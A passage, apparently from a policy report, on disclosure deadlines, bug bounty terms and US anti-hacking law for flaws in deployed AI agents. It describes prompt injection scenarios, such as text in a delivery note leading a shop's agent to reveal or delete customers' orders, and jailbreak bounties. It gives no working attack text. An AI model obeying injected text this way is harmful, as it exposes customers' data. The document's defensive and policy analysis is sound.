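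Many agent flaws are like this. If a researcher publishes the sentence that makes the furniture shop's agent read out addresses, anyone who reads it can repeat the attack by pasting it into a delivery note, so Project Zero's reassurance doesn't apply very well here. This is a reason to withhold the working text when a deadline passes without a fix, but not much of a reason to withhold the warning, because a shop can switch off its order search without knowing the exact sentence.

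### Deadlines for flaws in agents

For an agent, the right deadline depends largely on what would end the danger. In the simplest case, the platform runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor can add the missing permission check for every shop at once, so nobody needs the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a fix. Paradox.ai resolved the McHire flaws in about a day. Salesforce, however, needed between seven and eleven weeks for SalesBleed, so a strict 45-day limit would have forced publication before the repair. A sensible compromise is 45 days, extended to 90 if the vendor has confirmed the flaw and named a date for the fix.

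After a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, the researcher should check that the fix works and then publish fairly soon, perhaps within two weeks. This gives the vendor time to email its customers before they read about the flaw in the news. Zenity waited 37 days after Salesforce's fix, longer than a vendor needs to do that.

If each shop runs the platform on its own server, the danger continues until the shop installs the update. Project Zero's 90 days plus 30 fits this case well, and the researcher can withhold the working attack text during the 30 days. The vendor should still publish an advisory on the day it releases the update. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, since attackers study patches to learn what changed. A vendor that says nothing after the patch is therefore hiding the flaw mainly from its own customers.

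Sometimes the shops themselves must change a setting. Suppose the platform already has an option that limits searches to the logged-in customer, but hundreds of shops have left it off. There is no new code to write or test, so 90 days would be hard to justify. About 30 days is right, because the vendor needs perhaps two weeks to write and email instructions, and the shops need another two to act. Some shops will never act, as Stock and colleagues found with website owners, so waiting for all of them would mean waiting indefinitely. If only one shop has made the mistake, the researcher can wait until that shop has corrected it.

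The hardest case is a weakness with no complete fix, such as a model that is unusually likely to follow instructions in injected text. An embargo tied to a fix would never end, so the researcher needs to set a fixed publication date. Ninety days gives the provider time to try a mitigation and warn the platforms. There is precedent for a longer wait if many companies must coordinate. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that affected much of the industry, although it has extended its deadlines in only ten cases.

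On that date the researcher should publish the condition, the products tested and the ways to limit the damage. The researcher can withhold the exact text as long as it still works against systems that people rely on. Other researchers will reasonably object that they can't verify the finding without it, but the researcher can share it privately with a coordinator or a few reviewers. Deployers don't need the text to decide that an agent has too much access.

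| What ends the danger | Suggested deadline | When the details should appear |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor repairs its own servers | 45 days, or 90 with a dated plan | About two weeks after the repair |
| Each deployer installs an update | 90 days | Advisory with the update, attack text 30 days later |
| Each deployer changes a setting | 30 days | Warning and instructions first, attack text later |
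| Nothing ends it completely | 90 days, longer for many vendors | General description on the date, attack text withheld while it works |

These periods are judgments, and a researcher could defend somewhat different ones. They assume that nobody is already attacking. If someone is, seven days is a better limit in every row, because the attackers already have the information the embargo was meant to keep from them.

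Vendors can also end the wait by refusing to fix the flaw. Project Zero then publishes the technical details, reasoning that a vendor that doesn't consider the bug a security problem has little reason to object to public discussion of it. VulnCheck similarly says its timeline may no longer apply. Publishing after a refusal is a good way to discourage careless refusals, but the refusal may be a mistake by one person sorting through reports. GitHub, for example, later reversed its rejection of Guan's Copilot report. A researcher reporting a flaw in a deployed agent should reply once, say that publication will follow in two weeks, and use the time to warn any deployers who could protect themselves.

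### How long researchers have waited

The disclosures of 2025 and 2026 don't follow any one of these rules.

| Report | Sent | Made public | Days | Position at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHire, to Paradox.ai and McDonald's | 30 June 2025 | 9 July 2025, by Paradox.ai | 9 | Fixed |
| Comment and Control, to GitHub about Copilot | February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | About 66 | GitHub still exploring restrictions |
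| Adversa AI, to xAI | 3 June 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 78 | No substantive reply, according to Adversa AI |
| SalesBleed, to Salesforce | June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 86 to 115 | Fixed on 18 August |
| Comment and Control, to Anthropic about Claude Code | October 2025 | 15 April 2026 | About 180 | Partly mitigated |
| Eurostar chatbot | 11 June 2025 | 22 December 2025 | 194 | Fixes made, completeness uncertain |

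The longest wait occurred because Eurostar overlooked the report. It had little to do with engineering, since Eurostar could have taken the flawed chatbot offline. The six-month wait over Claude Code may partly reflect Guan's decision to test and report the other two products before publishing all three findings together. This avoided alerting attackers to the other two products, but users of Anthropic's agent heard nothing about a critical flaw for about twice Project Zero's 90 days.

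Adversa AI's correspondence with xAI is a useful case for deciding how long to wait when a company barely responds. *Policy Pulse* reports that Adversa AI sent its report on 3 June 2026 and received an acknowledgement with "no specifics and no mitigation timeline". It wrote again on 4 and 10 August, then published on 20 August, saying it had received no response. *Policy Pulse* describes this as eleven weeks of silence, which is slightly unfair because xAI did acknowledge the report at some point, though that confirmed only that the email had arrived. Adversa AI waited 33 days longer than CERT/CC would have, and 12 days less than Project Zero would have.

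A firm that gets no plan from the vendor has little basis for granting more time. The first follow-up that *Policy Pulse* mentions came two months after Adversa AI's report, and an earlier one might have made the firm's position clearer. A finder who writes at two weeks and again at a month, repeating the publication date each time, gives the vendor more chances to reply and less reason to complain later.

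### Does AI make embargoes pointless?

All these periods rest on the assumption that attackers probably won't find the same flaw in the meantime. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, questioned that assumption on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. His projects were receiving a flood of reports from people who had used language models to search for vulnerabilities. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw found this way again, and to "give up trying to pretend" that an embargo served a purpose. He also worried that AI companies might train on the private reports their users paste in, and so reveal a flaw to other users.

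Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied the same day that training was the lesser worry, because the relevant mailing lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. Unlike Stanley, he distinguished between flaws by how much computing it took to find them. A flaw found by feeding the code to a small model on a home computer is very likely to be found again, while one that took an AI company tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find may stay hidden for longer.

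Dahlman defended embargoes mainly for the sake of the maintainers who fix the vulnerabilities. He thought AI was speeding up reports more than fixes. He also thought that dropping the embargo would leave maintainers with no less work and make every report an emergency, so they would keep abandoning one repair to start another.

The argument was still going in May, when Alan Coopersmith pointed out that developers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to share Stanley's view. ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, called making reports public "careless" because it helps attackers and puts pressure on maintainers, while private reports let them work at their own pace. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that secrecy can also delay the patch, because maintainers take care to keep embargoed work private. If an attacker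 finds the same flaw with the same tool, that effort is wasted. ROI AI was posting from a sales address, and Bachmeyer suspected it was a marketing bot.

Bachmeyer's most practical suggestion was to watch for duplicate reports. A second independent report is evidence that the flaw is easy to find, and may be a reason to drop the embargo and hurry. This is better than a general rule about AI-assisted discovery because it uses evidence about the particular flaw. But an attacker who finds the flaw may tell nobody, so receiving only one report is weak evidence that the flaw is hard to find.

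The maintainers who want more time have a real workload problem. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before and taking longer than normal to repair flaws. Daniel Larson of CISA said that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check findings within the expected disclosure timelines. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software company, described finding flaws internally and then receiving reports of the same flaws from outsiders months later. His account supports both the maintainers' complaint about workload and Stanley's point about rediscovery.

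AI can also speed up repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. A large bank can afford that setup and can release new versions of its own software often. Open-source maintainers who answered the forum's survey tended to report little reduction in manual work.

The case for short embargoes is stronger for deployed agents than it was on oss-security. An attacker can look for flaws in the furniture shop's agent without its source code, by sending many messages through the chat window, and an AI model can automate those attempts. The vendor of a hosted platform can also often limit the damage within a day by switching off a tool, which a volunteer maintaining a widely installed library can't do for its users. A vendor that has switched off the tool can reasonably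 ask for more time to build the permanent repair than one that leaves it running.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

A large test of an embargo that autumn involved PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits and reported the problem, later called PHP2Shell, to the PHP Foundation. The PHP team planned to release its patches on 21 October at 2 pm GMT.

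Details of the vulnerabilities leaked about a day early. On 20 October, a Hacker News user posted the two CVE IDs and the range of vulnerable versions, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). The post gave the wrong release date and a severity score of 10.0, while the PHP team's score was 9.2. The team publicly confirmed the planned release and said it might release the patch sooner if more details came out or attacks began. The EU's computer emergency team advised organizations that couldn't patch immediately to consider taking their PHP applications off the public internet. Some sites shut down as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

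Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, had also shipped the fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are unconvincing and that Chainguard made the wrong decision. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the release. If attackers knew about the flaw on 17 October, the embargo was by then protecting them too. Even so, a single distributor shipping early could help only its own customers, while giving attackers a patch to study and use against everyone else.

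People on both sides of the oss-security argument could cite this case. The bugs went from harmless to critical within two years because someone built exploits with AI, which supports Stanley's doubts about keeping anything secret for long. But the embargo held long enough for the PHP team to prepare patches, and the leak set the team back about a day. Publishing Calif's findings when they first arrived would have left most of the web exposed with no patch to install. Whittaker writes that website owners largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

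The embargo's main weakness was the number of people who had to know about it. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures like this, involving many companies at once, as people use AI to examine the same basic software. An embargo for an agent platform is less likely to leak if it includes only a handful of parties. The platform's vendor should still decide beforehand, as the PHP team did, what would bring the release forward, because that decision is hard to make well in the hours after a leak.

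### The EU's reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, sets a different group of deadlines. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. They concern what a manufacturer tells the authorities, so they don't determine when a researcher may publish.

Learning that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in the product triggers the duties, as does a severe incident affecting the product's security. A researcher's own good-faith test doesn't count as exploitation. For example, Zenity's demonstration of SalesBleed to Salesforce would not by itself have triggered the duties, even if the Act had applied at the time and covered the product. If a researcher sees signs that someone else has already exploited the vulnerability, those signs belong in the first email, because they may trigger the duties.

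A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability has been exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, so a slow repair also delays that report. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Policy Pulse* noted shortly before the start date that manufacturers had not yet been able to practise on the reporting website. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and tell them about any steps they can take to protect themselves.

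These duties apply to manufacturers, which the Act defines as those who develop a product, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. The vendor of an agent platform that European shops install on their own servers is clearly a manufacturer. If attackers exploit the missing permission check, the vendor must report it.

A hosted agent is harder to classify. The Act covers remote processing only as part of a product that needs it to perform one of its functions, and only if the manufacturer designed the remote software or had it designed under its responsibility. If the platform vendor sells a phone app that shop staff use to supervise the agent, and the app depends on the vendor's servers, the relevant part of the hosted service probably falls within the Act. An agent that people reach only through a web page probably doesn't. Many cloud providers instead have incident-reporting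 duties under NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security.

The furniture shop is not a manufacturer when it runs somebody else's agent on its website, so the Act does not require it to report the flaw. It could become a manufacturer by publishing its own shopping app, even a free one, and an agent it built for that app could then be part of the product. If the agent is an outside vendor's standard service, the shop is still responsible for the app but probably not for the vendor's servers.

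The EU's data protection law normally requires the shop to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that someone has obtained customers' addresses, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours may start when the shop reads the researcher's email, and any embargo the researcher has agreed with the platform vendor does not extend the deadline.

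## What bug bounties and disclosure policies cover

The terms of a bug bounty often include an embargo, so researchers can agree to one without negotiating it. The terms also determine what researchers may test and which findings the company pays for.

### The terms of a bounty

Suppose the vendor of the furniture shop's platform runs a bounty. The bounty's scope lists the systems researchers may test, such as the vendor's website and its order-search software. Its eligibility rules determine which findings earn money, so the vendor could put the chat window in scope but not pay for a report that the chatbot wrote a rude limerick. To get paid, researchers normally accept confidentiality terms that limit what they can publish and when. The vendor offers a safe harbor to anyone who follows the rules.

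Many companies run their bounties through a specialist platform that supplies default terms, as OpenAI does with Bugcrowd. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, the first researcher to report a previously unknown issue earns a reward if the report leads to a change in code or configuration. That condition works for a missing permission check, but less well for a model that is unusually likely to obey injected text. If the vendor only adds a warning to its documentation, it owes the researcher nothing. Someone who reports a flaw second also gets no money, but must still follow the confidentiality terms. A company can override any of these defaults in its own program rules.

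### Whose agent a company can open to testing

The platform vendor can permit tests of its own servers, and the model provider can permit attacks on its own models. Neither can give permission on behalf of the furniture retailer, which runs the shop and holds its customers' addresses. The retailer can permit tests of its own agent, but that agent runs on the platform vendor's servers, so a test that might disrupt them needs the vendor's agreement too. The legal effect of permission varies by country, but one company's promise not to sue doesn't bind another.

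The large companies' rules set limits on research that involves third parties. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools), but requires researchers to comply with the terms of any third party involved. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude third-party websites. Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise anyone else's account.

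Researchers can partly get around the problem by opening their own account on the platform, building a test shop with invented customers, and attacking that. This would reveal flaws that every shop on the platform shares, such as a missing permission check or an unsafe default. To find a mistake in one shop's settings, such as the search limit that the furniture retailer's administrator removed, outsiders have to test that shop itself. They have permission to do so only if the retailer has published its own policy.

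HackerOne (2026), another bounty platform, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action, and to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized research. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the platform vendor adopts it and a researcher tests the furniture shop without asking, the shop has promised nothing, and the vendor's promise of support probably doesn't apply either.

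According to HackerOne's documentation, new programs include an older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, which covers activities such as probing a model's behavior and trying to bypass its safety measures. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a program's scope, so a company can promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still decline to pay for one.

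That still helps researchers, because many of them worry more about retaliation than about missing a reward. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. An exemption from the terms of service should reduce that risk, although HackerOne doesn't promise in its announcement that a researcher's account will stay open.

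HackerOne also recommends that a company not decide alone whether research was done in good faith. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne, but its policy of 7 May 2026 offers safe harbor to researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if people follow its guidelines, so this may rarely matter. But if a test had an unexpected side effect, the company it affected would also judge whether the researcher had acted in good faith.

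Publishing a safe harbor might also benefit the deployer. HackerOne, which sells bug bounty and disclosure programs, suggests that clear authorization may help distinguish a researcher's test from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. A deployer should ask a lawyer before relying on this.

### What AI vendors accept

The most thorough evidence on what companies accept is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh. The title comes from Google's explanation for having a separate channel for reporting abuse.

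Piao, Li and Woods took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's own website for a way to report vulnerabilities. Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address or channel. The researchers found nothing for the other 96, or 36%.

The team divided the 168 documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor, mostly taken from earlier research. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities. The team extracted 422 passages from these vendors' policies and classified them by theme. To check the method, two team members independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The team also used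 archived copies to trace 205 changes to AI-related terms between 2018 and August 2025.

They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What the vendors do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how to report AI vulnerabilities, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept vulnerability reports without mentioning AI in their own policies |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Offer no channel at all (96 vendors) or explicitly refuse AI reports (7 vendors) |

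"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name for this group, because most of the companies in it have no policy. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may also still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had such a policy, but it had fixed a vulnerability in which prompt injection let an attacker run code. A researcher couldn't have known from the policy that Cursor would accept such a report.

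In the proactive group, nine vendors, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 only added AI products or attack types to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing. OpenAI has since begun paying for some AI issues.

The figures on scope need more careful reading because their denominators are small. The denominators include only mentions of a type of flaw in policies, so they leave out the many vendors that didn't mention it.

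| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized data access | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 71% in the second row is the share of prompt injection mentions that put it in scope, not the share of AI vendors that accept such reports. Ten mentions put it in scope, which is at most 6% of the 168 documents and 4% of the 264 vendors. The share for hallucination is based on one acceptance in seven mentions. The paper's introduction gives it as 17%, apparently by dividing by the six exclusions instead of all seven mentions.

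Even so, the pattern is useful for writing reports. Vendors were more willing to accept flaws described by what an attacker could achieve than flaws described by a technique or a kind of bad output. A researcher who has found the furniture platform's missing permission check should therefore title the report "a customer can read other customers' orders" and explain the prompt injection further down. The vendors' reasons for excluding flaws also support this approach. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, and only two said patching was impossible.

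About two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI offered some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. Of the 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao, Li and Woods left out companies that merely install chatbots on their websites, so their study doesn't cover most deployers. The furniture retailer would be excluded, and we can't use the 36% figure to estimate how likely such a shop is to have a reporting channel. Small shops are probably less likely to have one than AI vendors. Very large deployers may be more likely to, since the paper cites an estimate that 72% of Fortune 100 companies have bounties. But Carroll and Curry could not find a public security contact for McDonald's.

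A few companies in the sample resemble deployers, and their policies differ widely. Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems, and the shopping site Skroutz excluded its chatbot. The travel site Priceline reviewed AI reports case by case and paid for those that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". Priceline's approach seems better for an agent that handles bookings, because it lets the company pay for a serious flaw that nobody thought to list.

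The paper also recommends that companies building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to the model provider or say which AI services they use. The furniture shop's platform vendor could do the second by adding one line to its security page, which would help researchers work out whom to notify.

### What the large AI companies pay for

Google moved its AI bounty out of its abuse program in 2025 to make the scope and rewards clearer, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. However, the program pays for "rogue actions" and leaks of sensitive data, and prompt injection is a common way to cause both in an agent. This probably means that Google won't pay someone just for getting a model to obey hostile text, but will pay if the agent then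 does something harmful. Google did pay Guan for Comment and Control, which relied on prompt injection.

OpenAI has two bounty programs, and which one a report falls under affects how much the researcher earns. The security bounty pays for conventional vulnerabilities. The safety bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, accepts abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, including attacks in which third-party text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful.

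| Program | Agent flaws it covers | Published reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI program | Rogue actions, leaks of sensitive data, help with phishing | Up to $20,000 for a rogue action, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Usually up to $30,000 for critical flaws, exceptionally $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
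| OpenAI's safety bounty | Third-party text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic's bounty | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code | $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads to a documentation update |

The Google amounts come from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the current security rewards, and Quinn, of the news site Digit, gives the safety maximum at launch. All these programs cover the companies' own products, so a leak at the furniture shop wouldn't qualify just because the shop's agent used one of their models.

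OpenAI's staff may move a report from one program to the other. An attack that makes a ChatGPT agent leak a user's files could arguably belong in either, but the security program's reward for exceptional findings is more than thirteen times the safety program's maximum, even before bonuses. Researchers and OpenAI therefore have opposing financial interests in whether a borderline finding counts as a security vulnerability.

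The safety bounty's 50% threshold has a practical purpose, since models give varying answers and engineers need to reproduce a problem to fix it. But it is a poor measure of danger when an attacker can keep trying. If an injected instruction works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker could easily leave text in 20 delivery notes. A fairer rule would consider both how often an attack works and how easily someone can repeat it.

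Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main bounty and gives researchers a separate email address for reporting them. It pays for some jailbreaks through other programs. One, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of a system designed to block information about chemical, biological and similar weapons.

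Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated critical, and its response included a documentation update. The policy's $100 award for documentation updates may explain the amount, but Anthropic paid him six months before the date of this version of the policy, so the match could be a coincidence. Either way, a reward that depends on what the company changes can be very low for a serious flaw, especially if the company leaves most of the repair to its users.

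Anthropic also counts new products and features in beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards when the most people are trying them out. It treats the user as responsible if they let Claude Code, its programming agent, edit files without asking and other software on the machine then runs one of those files. This resembles the CVE rule on well-documented changes to default settings.

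Microsoft's payouts are harder to compare. Piao, Li and Woods found that Microsoft had changed its AI-related terms more often than any other vendor, mostly to refine how it evaluates and prices reports. They also found that it publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws. In July 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, split its bounty program into a public program and a private one (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

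Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its separate bounty for open-source software after a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration. OpenAI instead raised its rewards and added a bonus for high-quality reports. OpenAI's approach is better for a newcomer with one good finding, but it works only if the company has the capacity to read all the other reports.

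### Does payment buy silence?

TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI's new bug bounty barred researchers from publishing the vulnerabilities they submitted. It noted a long-standing complaint that such terms deprive researchers of credit and let companies fix flaws without telling anyone. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI aimed to authorize publication within 90 days. Researchers still needed permission if OpenAI missed that target.

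Bugcrowd's default terms are stricter. A submission stays confidential unless the company agrees to publication, even if the company has rejected it. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current and future rewards for work on any company's products on the platform. Bugcrowd advises researchers who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope finding to send it directly to the company. But they may not know it is out of scope until the company has closed the report. Someone could submit the furniture platform's missing permission check in good faith, see the vendor dismiss it as "just prompt injection", and then be unable to warn the shops.

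Companies reply that they need some control over timing to protect their users. Anthropic's policy says the company fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the date, which is a reasonable request and a normal part of coordinated disclosure. But the policy also bars researchers from revealing even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone else without Anthropic's written permission, and it sets no deadline for Anthropic to answer. A default date after which researchers could treat silence as consent would give Anthropic time for repairs without giving it a veto.

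The case for complete confidentiality is stronger when the finding itself is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants were looking for a single prompt that would make the model answer five questions on biological safety, and publishing such a prompt could help someone misuse the model. The case is weaker for most agent flaws, because a useful warning about them needn't include a working attack.

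Guan's case supports only part of the complaint. The Next Web criticized the three companies for paying him quietly, but the payments didn't stop him from publishing his findings. The companies didn't issue an advisory to users, and changing the confidentiality terms in their bounties wouldn't have made them issue one.

For deployed agents, the most harmful effect of these terms may be that they stop researchers from privately warning deployers. Anthropic makes a partial exception by letting researchers report similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services. A researcher could therefore tell the furniture shop about a flaw in its own agent, but probably not about a flaw in Anthropic's product that put the shop at risk. Anyone who expects to warn several companies should read the terms before submitting, and may have to give up the reward and report by email.

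The CVE Program requires CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to accept requests for CVE IDs without restrictive terms (rule 3.2.4.2). OpenAI and Anthropic are both CNAs, so neither can now make a confidential bounty the only way to request an ID.

The rule protects the CVE record, which can be very short, but doesn't give a researcher the right to publish a full account. It also doesn't clearly release a researcher from bounty terms they have already accepted, so a researcher who wants a CVE ID should request it through the unrestricted route before submitting the report for payment. The rule doesn't apply to companies that aren't CNAs, which include nearly every shop, bank or airline that runs an agent.

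## Testing someone else's agent under US law

A researcher who wants to test whether the furniture shop's agent will reveal other customers' orders often has no permission to do so. Whether the test is legal then depends on anti-hacking law, which in the United States mainly means the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1984 as a fairly narrow law against computer trespass and has widened it since. Security researchers have long complained that it discourages useful work. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) pointed out that testing the security of any system in live use could violate it.

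### What the Act prohibits

The provision that matters most to researchers applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information from a protected computer. Access is "without authorization" when an outsider has no permission to use the computer, and someone "exceeds authorized access" when they may use part of it but go into a part they may not. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper on prompt injection by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, explains that courts treat any computer connected to the internet as protected.

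| Part of section 1030 | What the accuser has to prove | Example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorization, or beyond it, that obtains information | A tester reads a stranger's order |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, information, code or command, and intentionally causing damage without authorization | Text in a delivery note makes the agent delete orders, as its writer intended |
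| (a)(5)(B) and (C) | Intentional access without authorization that causes damage, recklessly under (B), or with resulting loss under (C) | An intruder crashes the order system by accident |
| (g), private lawsuits | One of these violations plus a qualifying harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 in one year | The shop pays an investigator to find out what the tester saw |

"Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Reading a stranger's address probably isn't damage, because it changes nothing, but redirecting someone's sofa delivery might be.

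The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts the cost of responding to an offense as a loss, and an outside investigator's bill could pass the Act's $5,000 threshold within days. But the Supreme Court has described loss as the technological harm that naturally results from hacking, so it is unclear how much a company can recover for investigating an intrusion that caused no such harm.

The $5,000 threshold also matters in criminal cases. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, notes that prosecutors are likely to charge a felony if the stolen information was worth more than that. A full customer list might be worth that much, but a chatbot's system prompt is harder to price.

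### *Van Buren* and its gates

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, searched a database he was allowed to use for work so that he could sell information to a man who was part of an FBI sting. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access. The Court reversed, holding that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Because Van Buren was entitled to open the records, his improper purpose did not make the search a violation of the Act.

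The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. If the gate is up, going through it for a forbidden purpose doesn't violate this part of the Act. Suppose the furniture shop's terms of use forbid visitors to "probe or test" the chat agent. Anyone may open the chat window, so a researcher who breaks that rule resembles Van Buren. The shop might sue for breach of contract, but its CFAA claim would be weak.

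The Court left open two questions that matter for agents. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can. It also had no reason to consider what an "area" is inside a system built around a language model. Albert and colleagues consider this second question a central issue for prompt injection. The shop's order database is easy to recognize as a separate area, but the system prompt is harder to classify because the model processes it in the same stretch of text as the customer's message.

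### Is persuading a chatbot a form of hacking?

Kilovaty argues that getting around a generative AI system's restrictions can be unauthorized access. Developers use code to restrict what the system will produce, so someone who knowingly evades the restriction has bypassed a barrier to access. In his view, the output counts as information obtained from the computer, even if the system generated it on the spot, and carefully writing a prompt to defeat the restriction shows intent. He compares this with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers "unauthorized and illegal", although the attacker only types into a field open to everyone on the website.

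The main objection, which Kilovaty acknowledges, also comes from Kerr's work. Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a "speed bump" and argues that only bypassing a real barrier should be a crime. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests looks more like a speed bump, because it varies with the wording of the request and ordinary users get past it by accident. If David C is right that nothing inside a model enforces a boundary between instructions and data, then the comparison with SQL injection also fails where Kilovaty's argument depends on it, because the model has no barrier of its own to bypass.

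Albert and colleagues think one could reasonably argue that both direct and indirect prompt injection violate the Act, even in good-faith testing. They also think *Van Buren* leaves room for narrower readings, and they explore a First Amendment defense, since prompts are often just English sentences. They want Congress to limit liability for good-faith researchers, and they do not endorse prosecutions.

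A company may be quick to call prompting "hacking". In February 2024 OpenAI told a federal court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, so the court didn't have to decide whether the prompts violated the CFAA.

The argument for liability seems weak when the agent only reveals its own instructions or says something it shouldn't, because the shop invited the public to type into the chat window and its own server sent the answer. The argument is stronger when the agent provides something that was blocked elsewhere on the website. If a login protects each customer's orders and a tester gets the agent to retrieve another customer's, the tester has obtained a record from an area that was off limits to them.

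The hardest case is one where the retailer connected the search tool without any permission check. A login still protects orders on the website, so the retailer can say that everyone knew they were private. The tester can answer that nothing restricted access through the search tool. An implicit policy may be enough for a CVE ID, but it would be a weak basis for a criminal conviction.

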